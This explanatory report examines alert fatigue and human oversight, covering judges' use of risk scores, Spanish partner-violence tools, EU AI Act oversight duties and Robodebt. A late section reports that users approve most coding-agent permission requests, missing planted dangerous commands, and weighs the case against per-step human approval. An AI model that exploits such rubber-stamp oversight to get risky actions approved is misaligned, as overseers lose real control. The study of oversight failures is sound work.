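Judges often respond differently to the same risk score, depending on which judge hears the case and sometimes on what happened in an unrelated case. None of the main studies isolates fatigue from repeated warnings as a cause. Their evidence mostly suggests that judges disagree with the tool, use other information about the defendant differently, or fear blame.

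### What the judge sees

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the tool that judges use in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm uses facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The judge receives both scores in a report. The algorithm recommends detention in about 16 percent of cases, when the score for a new arrest is 6. Otherwise it recommends release, with or without check-ins.

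The report also contains information that the algorithm doesn't use, such as whether the defendant is homeless. In one example, the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. A court officer recommended something harsher because the defendant seemed to threaten others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. Judges usually decide from the report alone, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

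A nurse can leave an alarm unanswered, but a judge has to decide every case, whether or not the algorithm recommends detention. Warnings are much rarer in court. The 62 judges in the study each received about 100 detention recommendations on average over 41 months, or two or three a month, though full-time judges would have received many more. The intensive care monitors that Drew and colleagues studied sounded an alarm about every eight minutes at each bed. Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to overload these judges, although a judge with many short hearings may still skim the reports.

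Learned distrust is more plausible. The study's figures imply that about 29 percent of the defendants whom judges released against a detention recommendation later missed court or were arrested again, so a judge who ignores the warning will usually see nothing go wrong. But judges get little feedback on whether the warnings were right, because a defendant who is arrested again generally goes before a different judge, and nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. Habituation is also possible, because every report has the same layout.

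### Kentucky judges went back to their old habits

The result that most resembles alert fatigue comes from Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that effect had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

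Habituation would produce a fading response like this one, but the judges were drifting away from advice to release people. Judges tired of warnings would release more high-risk defendants, whereas these judges went back to requiring money bail from people the tool rated as fairly low-risk. In the terms used for alarms, their reliance fell, not their compliance. The result doesn't rule out habituation, because judges who stopped reading the assessments altogether might also return to old habits. It could equally mean that the judges had never agreed with the policy and felt less pressure to follow it as time passed.

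Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk prediction. Between 2011 and 2013, the risk predictions that Kentucky judges received stayed the same, but only some cases came with a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The judges can't have been responding to new information about risk, because the predictions were the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation lessens the consequences of a mistake for judges, because it reduces their liability if a released defendant commits a crime.

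Fear of blame can also make the same judge inconsistent over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Whether a high-risk defendant was detained could therefore depend on how close the decision was to an election. Fatigue is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it would have to lift just before the vote and return soon after.

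Kentucky judges also made different decisions about Black and white defendants with the same score, according to an earlier paper by Albright cited in *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022). Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties adopted the new recommendations more readily. But individual judges also departed from the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges may have based some of these departures on facts that the score left out. Fatigue alone wouldn't explain the racial difference.

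### Virginia judges disagreed with the tool about young people

Virginia adopted risk assessment for sentencing statewide in 2002, hoping to reduce its prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied risk assessment in Virginia and Kentucky. *Roadblock to Reform*, the American Constitution Society's summary of their findings, reports that many judges ignored the recommendations.

Their longer paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, which first circulated in 2019, found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time. As in Kentucky, habituation could explain the decline, but the evidence doesn't show that it did.

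The paper explains one large group of departures more clearly. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. These judges departed from the tool's advice because they thought a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk, not because they had private information, since the tool already uses the defendant's age. If every judge makes the same allowance for youth, the decisions depart from the tool's advice without being inconsistent.

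In sexual offence cases, Stevenson and Doleac describe the score as "a sort of second opinion" that made judges more comfortable being lenient with the lowest-risk offenders. This fits Albright's explanation for Kentucky, since a judge can point to the score if the offender commits another crime.

Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, discuss another possibility, the "treatment-resource hypothesis" that judges are less likely to keep low-risk offenders out of prison where there are few treatment programmes to send them to. Two offenders with the same score could then get different sentences because they live in different places, even if both judges read the score carefully and reasoned the same way.

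### Are the overrides any good?

The mid-Atlantic study is the most detailed test of whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. It covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release. Out of 1,000 cases, that means roughly the following:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cases | Judge follows it | Judge overrides it |
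|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 160 | 74 detained | 86 released |
| Release | 840 | 739 released | 101 detained |

Alert fatigue could account for some of the 86 releases, because a judge who has stopped heeding warnings would ignore recommendations to detain. It can't easily account for the 101 detentions, more than half of the overrides, because in those cases the judge was stricter than the algorithm's recommendation.

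The judges also still paid attention to the recommendations, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain.

A simple comparison of judges by how many of their released defendants got into trouble would be unfair, because a judge who releases more people takes more risks. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

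effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the comparison group is the 80 percent the algorithm ranks as safest. A positive result means the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their records show how the whole group behaves. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone below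 that score. They repeated this for a series of scores.

By this method, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 percent in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

They also estimate that 69 percent of judges would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random. That estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90 percent figure. It depends on what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had released all defendants. The estimate for that rate is 14.7 percent, slightly below the 15.9 percent among the people judges actually released. This would mean that the people judges jailed were safer on average than those they released,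 but the 14.7 percent figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the two rates could be equal.

Judges might also look worse than they are if they care about something the measure leaves out. The law in this city tells them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might worry more about violence than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Different priorities therefore probably don't explain most of the gap, at least where the law gives judges a single aim. The result doesn't apply to sentencing, where Virginia's judges could legitimately consider blame.

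### Why some judges do better

The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent, so a defendant could be about six times as likely to stay in jail with the strictest judge as with the most lenient. These rates are estimates, and chance probably exaggerates the extremes. Even judges with similar release rates differed greatly in how often the defendants they released got into trouble.

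Much of this variation was stable. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second. Passing tiredness would not produce these lasting differences. Some judges could be permanently more fatigued than others, but years of experience didn't predict performance, which it might have done if exposure to the reports gradually wore judges down.

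Judges' override rates didn't predict their performance either. Judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as judges who didn't, and both groups gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm already used. A court therefore couldn't identify its worst judges by counting overrides, for the same reason that override rates can't identify the most dangerous clinic.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. Less skilled judges were more reluctant than skilled ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release people when officers had warned of aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, less skilled judges reported giving far more weight to race, while skilled judges reported giving more to mental health, substance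 abuse and ability to pay.

This evidence supports the idea that good overrides come from private information and bad ones from misread information. It is less direct than the 90 percent result because the study couldn't reliably identify which judges were skilled. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

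Judges also changed their decisions after dramatic events. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the judge's next four shifts, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, returning to normal by the fourth. The less skilled judges accounted for the drop, which was larger for non-white defendants, at about 10 points.

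The later defendants had no connection to the violent crime, and the judge usually hadn't released the person accused of it. The book *Noise* calls this occasion noise. It differs from fatigue because the judges became more cautious. This resembles the junior doctor's observation that an error restores attention for a time, but the judges' extra caution didn't measurably reduce misconduct among the people they released.

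### A trial that withheld the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge received a risk assessment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed nearly 1,900 cases from the trial. Providing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour. There is only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

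If a judge decides the same way with and without a score, the judge may be ignoring the score, or may have read the same criminal record and reached the same conclusion unaided. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025), a later analysis of the trial, found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. This study and the mid-Atlantic one examined different tools and decisions and measured accuracy differently, so both could be right. But the mid-Atlantic result does not show that judges everywhere should defer to a score.

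The Dane County trial compared cases with and without an assessment, which does not isolate fatigue. To do that, researchers would have to vary how many warnings a judge receives, or how many of them turn out to be false, and then measure the response to the same later warning. They could run a weaker test with records from the mid-Atlantic court, which sits day and night and assigns cases nearly at random, by checking whether a judge who has just seen several detention recommendations is more likely to ignore the next. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for differences between shifts, which makes the comparison between judges fairer but removes one of the patterns that researchers would look for when studying fatigue.

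### The dispute over parole before lunch

The best-known evidence that judges become inconsistent as they work comes from a study of parole rulings, not alerts. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of each session, almost none by the end, and about 65 percent again after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions exhaust judges, who then make the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

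The cases did not come in random order, which makes this pattern less alarming. *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reports that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account. The success rates partly support them, because even if every prisoner at the start had a lawyer and none at the end did, these averages would produce a fall from 35 to 15 percent, much smaller than the one observed.

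Scheduling could explain more of the decline. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, points out that favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. A judge who has six minutes left before lunch and can guess how long a case will take may start only a short one. The last rulings before the break would then be mostly refusals, even if the judge was as alert and fair as at the start of the day. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce a substantial decline in favourable rulings. Some effect of tiredness or hunger may remain, but the original figures can't show how large it is.

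Even if the whole effect were real, it would be decision fatigue, not alert fatigue. No automated system was warning the parole judges, so they had no alerts to distrust or grow used to. Ignoring warnings about dangerous people would also have made them more lenient, but they became harsher.

### Partner violence in Spain: the danger of a low score

The opposite failure is to accept a score without checking it enough. Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. The system, which Morondo Taramundi describes as semi-automated, estimates the risk that the woman will suffer violence again, and police assign protection measures to match that risk.

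Officers can change the rating, but Eticas' *Adversarial Audit of the VioGén System* (2024) reports that they keep it in about 95 percent of cases. This doesn't prove automation bias, just as a 95 percent override rate wouldn't prove alert fatigue. Officers may have checked the ratings and agreed with them. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know how often officers kept a rating that the evidence in front of them contradicted. Officers who accept nearly every rating treat cases with the same score alike, but they also repeat the system's errors.

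The Basque Country has its own tool, the EPV, and a revised version, the EPV-R. A police officer answers 20 questions about matters such as weapons, threats and jealousy. The score goes to court with the police report, and the judge decides whether to order the man to stay away. Some judges have to decide within an hour.

Valdivia and colleagues, one of whom is a Basque judge, analysed the published results from the tool's development. Police had classified 1,081 cases as severe or less severe violence, and 269 were severe. At the recommended threshold, the tool rated 280 cases as high risk, and 129 of these (46 percent) were severe. Of the 801 cases it rated as lower risk, 140 were severe, so a low rating was wrong about one time in six. In the chemical plant experiments, by contrast, silence from the least accurate alarm was wrong only 2 percent of the time. A judge therefore has much less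 reason to be reassured by a low score than participants in those experiments had to be reassured by a silent alarm.

These figures may not describe the tool that judges see today. *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country*, a published response to the paper, objects that they come from a pilot version. The figures also measure how well the questionnaire reproduced the police's classification of past violence, not whether it predicted later attacks. Valdivia and colleagues note that few studies compare the scores with what happened next.

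Other weaknesses could make judges inconsistent even if they always followed the score. For one question, officers must decide whether the man shows "very intense" jealousy, and two officers may decide differently. If an officer leaves questions blank, the revised version can fill the gaps with averages, and the judge isn't told. "Low risk" means low compared with other men reported to the police, but a judge may take it to mean hardly any risk.

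The paper describes one case in which a judge rejected a low score. A woman it calls María reported her former husband, who was stalking her and her daughter by walking around outside their home and ringing the entryphone. The tool's questions didn't cover this behaviour, so it rated him as low risk, but the judge considered the case high risk. He said he had tried repeatedly to find out what the scores were based on, without success, and that a defence lawyer could use a low score against his assessment. A more hesitant judge might have accepted the low score.

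The EDPS presents the Basque courts as an example of poor human oversight, and says that in some instances people followed the tool's recommendations "without critical evaluation". Its source, the paper by Valdivia and colleagues, doesn't document any such instance. The paper warns that judges might defer to the score, but its only first-hand account comes from a judge who did the opposite, and it has no data on how often other judges follow or reject the scores. It is reasonable to worry that judges will routinely accept a score when they have an hour to decide and no explanation of it, but nobody has yet shown how common this is in Basque courts.

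## Does requiring a person to review each case prevent the problem?

A review requirement can make a person respond to every case, but they can still do so without examining it. Someone who would have ignored an alert can clear it with one click instead, and the case will be logged as reviewed. Reviewers also need time, information and the authority to disagree, and a legal duty to review doesn't guarantee any of these.

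### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many uses in employment, education, migration and essential services. Both the providers that supply these systems and the deployers that use them have duties. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

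- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- bring the system to a safe stop.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

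Neither article limits how many alerts or cases an overseer may receive, or sets a minimum time for each review. A lawyer could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that produces 1,000 alerts a day, or that "necessary support" includes enough staff. Both readings are reasonable, but a deployer couldn't work out a staffing level from them, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

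Automation bias is the only human weakness that Article 14 names. Training against it teaches overseers to doubt the system's output, which won't help a nurse who already dismisses true alarms.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. If each person confirms 10 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1 percent. But two people who have grown used to clicking "confirm" on the same system will make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to 10 percent.

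These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates. It is therefore too early to know whether the Act improves oversight.

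Even then, regulators may find it hard to tell, because an inspector can check that a system has a stop button more easily than whether a tired operator would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover effective oversight, and notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and working context as causes of automation bias. The same criticism applies to alert fatigue, because the deployer usually decides how many people share the alerts.

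### Why overseers approve bad decisions

The 2025 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists mistaken assumptions that organisations make about the people who oversee automated systems. One is that a person with the formal power to override a system can use that power in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

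Requiring a person to review each case also assumes that reviewers will try to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported, and often produced debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Their managers had set targets that rewarded the number of notices over accuracy.

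Neither case is clear evidence of alert fatigue. A Polish adviser could have read every file closely and still kept a wrong category because a manager had forbidden changes. Having fewer cases would have given advisers more time but would not have allowed them to correct the category. When overseers approve nearly everything, a regulator needs to find out whether they are overloaded, convinced the system is right, or following orders, because each problem needs a different solution.

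EDPS also describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

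In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. She called this "an impossible task" because the person can't verify every step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Her argument is strongest for fast calculations and weaker when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, for example that a patient's electrode is loose.

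The EDPS recommends that outside auditors check for alert fatigue and assess whether overseers have enough time and information to intervene. These checks would fill part of the gap in the Act's two articles, but they are not legally required.

### Judges as overseers

Courts that use high-risk AI systems may ask the judges who receive a system's advice to oversee it as well. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers whether this would satisfy the AI Act, given judges' skills, duties, motivations and biases. It concludes that the task is too big for these judges alone and proposes another way to involve judges.

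Evidence from American courts supports that conclusion. Judges see one case at a time and get little feedback, so they are unlikely to notice if a tool overrates people without a telephone, for example. Someone who compares the scores and outcomes of several thousand defendants could find such an error easily.

But that person couldn't have helped María, whose judge saw a danger that the Basque tool's questions didn't cover. A court needs both someone to look for faults in the system as a whole and judges who can reject a score in a particular case. If the same judge has to do both jobs, it's likely that nobody will look for faults in the system.

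### Is it still worth reviewing every case?

The main arguments for mandatory review are that it makes someone accountable, helps people contest decisions and catches rare errors. A person who loses a benefit can ask a named official for reasons, and that official can consider facts that the software never received. Reviewing cases only when people complain would miss those who don't know that an automated decision took place.

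An organization could also check only a sample of decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts that this may be the only practical option when there are very many decisions, but notes that the check happens after a decision has taken effect and does not protect people outside the sample. Reviewing every case avoids both problems, provided that reviewers actually examine each one.

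Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often reviewers spoil decisions that were right. It does so if:

error rate × share of wrong decisions corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right decisions spoiled

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of those, but they also change 0.5 percent of the 9,900 right decisions, which adds about 50 new errors and brings the total to about 110. To reduce the total, these reviewers would have to wrongly change fewer than about 0.4 percent of the right decisions, and that limit gets stricter as the system gets more accurate. This calculation counts all errors equally. If wrongly refusing a benefit does far more harm than wrongly granting one, a review that mostly corrects refusals could be worthwhile even if it adds errors.

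Review that catches only some errors also makes decisions less consistent. Software that follows fixed rules gives two people with identical records the same wrong decision, but reviewers may correct only one of them. The other person can then also complain of unequal treatment.

The strongest argument against weak review is that it can encourage organisations to use worse systems. The EDPS warns that they may test less thoroughly if they expect people to catch the errors. In the example, suppose a company relies on its reviewers and launches a system that makes 200 errors instead of 100. If the reviewers correct 40 percent of them and add no new ones, 120 errors remain, which is more than the better system would have made without review.

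### How liability can add warnings

Like the makers of hospital monitors, other suppliers have a reason to warn too often, because a warning shifts blame to the person who ignores it. Useless warnings also take up the customer's time and almost none of the supplier's. If a warning takes five seconds to dismiss and is useful once in 10,000 times, the customer's staff spend about 14 hours dismissing warnings for each one that helps.

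Some technology companies describe a similar shift of blame with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out actions on their own. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replied to a US government request for advice on agent security in January 2026. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, its summary of that reply, warns that if people must approve every action, they start approving by reflex, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". IBM calls the practice "liability laundering", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Both companies sell AI systems, and customers can use more agents if they don't have to approve every step.

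The AI Act supports this argument only in part. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who reviews the cases. A provider that overwhelms overseers with warnings has arguably broken its duty to make effective oversight possible. Giving a warning doesn't excuse a provider under either article, but the articles set no rules on compensation, so they don't settle who would pay after an ignored alert.

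Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement could even lead to more warnings, because the easiest way to claim compliance may be to put a notice on every screen, which users would soon stop reading.

The EDPS thinks investigators too often blame the operator. When a controller misses a critical alert, it wants them to ask why the system "allow[ed] an unmanaged alert burden" and why the procedures were inadequate. This is sound advice for preventing accidents, but it doesn't show how the law assigns blame now. The incentive to over-warn is easy to explain, but these sources don't measure how many alerts it causes.

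### When AI agents ask for permission

Many coding agents ask the user for approval before a risky step, such as deleting files. The request is an alert, and clicking yes overrides it. A user who clicks yes without reading shows both alert fatigue, because they have stopped paying attention to the alert, and automation bias, because they are trusting the agent too much.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

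An approval rate can't show by itself whether a reviewer is catching dangerous requests, just as an override rate can't show whether doctors are ignoring alerts that matter. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. One reviewer reads them all and rejects the 10, along with 20 harmless requests that would waste time. Another rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the second probably approves most of the dangerous ones.

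| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests rejected, out of 10 | 10 | 0.3 on average |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 990 | 20 | 29.7 on average |

The comparison with plans is also inconclusive. It shows that users will refuse an agent's request when they care about the answer. But people may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design, and they have fewer reasons to object to a routine command.

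Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. An outside research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. (No dangerous command ran, whatever they clicked.)

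Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like habituation, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. But about 83 percent approved the command even early on, so fatigue that builds up during a session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may already have learned to click yes in similar tools, and others may not have recognised the danger.

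Developers might do better on their own projects, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But even if developers caught dangerous commands four times as often as these testers, they would still miss nearly half of them. Anthropic published the test results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

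Many users avoid some or all of the requests. By June 2026, about half of those who used the tool from a command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Across all users, 62 percent had at some time switched the requests off or told the tool to stop asking about a particular kind of command.

### What Amazon says about human review

In a 2026 interview reported by The Next Web, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argued against routine approval. He said that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with nurses who stop answering alarms. This is an experienced engineer's opinion, and the report gives no measurements to support it.

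His alternative is to record who deployed each agent and hold that person responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. This removes many pointless clicks, but an employee could still be unfairly blamed for an action they never saw.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, still wants a person to make the final decision when an agent could change valuable production data, move money or send sensitive information outside the company. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI help, after internal documents described a "trend of incidents". Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice an agent had taken from an outdated internal guide. A senior engineer who knew the guide was out of date might well have caught the mistake.

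### Thirty-six seconds per request

A review duty can quickly become impossible to carry out. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 requests an hour, and software sends 10 percent of the requests to one person. That person gets 100 requests an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes three minutes, they can do only 20 an hour. The other 80 will wait, or the reviewer will click through them without a proper check.

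The company could send the reviewer only 2 percent of the requests, but this works only if the software picks the right ones. It could also hire four more reviewers so that each has enough time, but they might treat identical requests differently.

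## What reduces the number of ignored alerts, and at what cost?

Organisations can remove alerts, make them easier to judge, send them to someone else, or block a risky action until a person responds. Blocking has the best trial evidence, but it has also delayed treatment that patients needed. Many of the other remedies, especially those meant to make decisions more consistent, have been recommended with little or no testing.

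A remedy for alert fatigue should get people to respond to more of the real problems. A drop in ignored alerts isn't enough to show that it does, because a hospital could reduce that number to zero by switching off its monitors.

### Removing alerts

The simplest remedy is to switch off alerts that people rarely act on. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Only a quarter replied. Of the respondents who prescribed, 81 percent said there were too many alerts, and 55 percent said they sometimes dismissed one without reading it.

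The hospital then removed two pop-ups. One told doctors that a drug was "powerful" but didn't require them to do anything. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions with many drugs. Together they had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month.

Takizawa and colleagues compared prescribing in the 12 months before and after the pop-up was removed. The share of prescriptions that included a powerful drug began to fall slightly. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase. They still conclude that the removal did not significantly alter prescribing. The government had introduced the payment rule to discourage doctors from prescribing too many drugs at once, so the unpopular pop-up may have slightly reduced such prescribing. But the study had no comparison hospital, so something else may have caused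 the rise.

The researchers saw no patient harm linked to removing the two pop-ups. The main reason for removing them was to get doctors to pay more attention to the remaining alerts, but the researchers didn't measure whether this happened. They measured how often doctors prescribed the drugs concerned.

Requiring a more extreme reading to trigger an alert can remove many more alerts, but more real problems will be missed. For example, after Dartmouth-Hitchcock lowered its oxygen limit to 80 percent, a patient whose level settled at 84 percent would no longer set off an alarm. Delaying the alert has a similar drawback, as the five-minute wait in Syracuse showed.

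### Merging duplicates

Merging repeated alerts seems safer because the information still reaches someone. About a quarter of the reminders in the New York clinics were repeats, so many could be merged. In security centres, software can combine hundreds of related alerts into a single incident for an analyst to investigate.

But merging also removes the chance to answer a later alert after ignoring the first. In the earlier example, an officer who answered 30 percent of alerts at random had a 97 percent chance of answering at least one of ten alerts about the same person under supervision. If the software merges the ten into one, that chance drops to 30 percent. The officer would have to answer nearly every merged alert to be as likely to respond as before.

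There is little evidence on whether people respond that much better in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, the 2026 survey of the field, includes 30 core studies on grouping alerts and reconstructing attacks, none of which tested its method in a working security centre or on alerts from one. One system made the record of events that an analyst has to read 97.5 percent smaller, but according to the survey, this kind of summary can obscure rare attack paths.

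### Alarm-rate targets in industry

The industrial standards EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running. ISA-18.2 puts the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes, and defines a flood as more than ten in that time. It says a plant should spend less than about 1 percent of its time in a flood, and suggests giving about 5 percent of alarms the highest priority. On the Mediterranean gas platform that Foord described, half of the alarms had the highest priority.

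To meet the targets, engineers ask what the operator is supposed to do about each alarm. If the answer is nothing, they delete the alarm or turn it into a log entry.

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The intensive care monitors that Drew and colleagues studied gave 187 audible alarms per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear them at a rate of about 374 a day, well above even the upper limit for a plant operator. The limits may not suit a ward, where a nurse can often assess an alarm at a glance, but hospitals have no equally well-known limit of their own.

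These targets are based on surveys, experience and engineering judgment rather than on trials that assigned some plants to adopt them. They also limit the number of alarms without measuring how useful each one is. A manager can meet a target by deleting a useful alarm, and the disabled altitude warning at Guam would have met any target because it never sounded. Average alarm rates can also hide floods, so the standards set separate limits for floods.

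### Making alerts easier to judge

Graded alerts let people see which to answer first. The detector in the earlier example gave about 10 true alerts and 500 false ones in 10,000 cases. If the software marked only the alerts that also passed the higher threshold as urgent, about 59 would be urgent, nine of them true. The remaining alerts, about 450, would contain about one true alert. A busy person could start with the urgent ones, and someone with more time could still look through the rest, which a higher threshold would have removed.

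In *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) reviewed 39 articles published between 2007 and 2017 to find out whether grading and other design changes lead doctors to accept more drug alerts. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription. They didn't count choosing "will monitor", because an earlier study had found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of the cases where a prescriber promised it.

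The most common design was a pop-up that interrupted the prescriber, and prescribers accepted its advice least often. Some hospitals graded their pop-ups by risk, added buttons for common corrections, or required a reason for an override. Hussain and colleagues found no evidence that any of these changes raised acceptance.

Grading could still work without changing the overall acceptance rate, because doctors should then accept more of the urgent alerts and perhaps fewer of the minor ones. Hussain and colleagues also left out studies of changes to a whole alert system that reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts, in case researchers had picked their most flattering results. The precaution was sensible, but it removed some of the studies most likely to show whether grading had worked.

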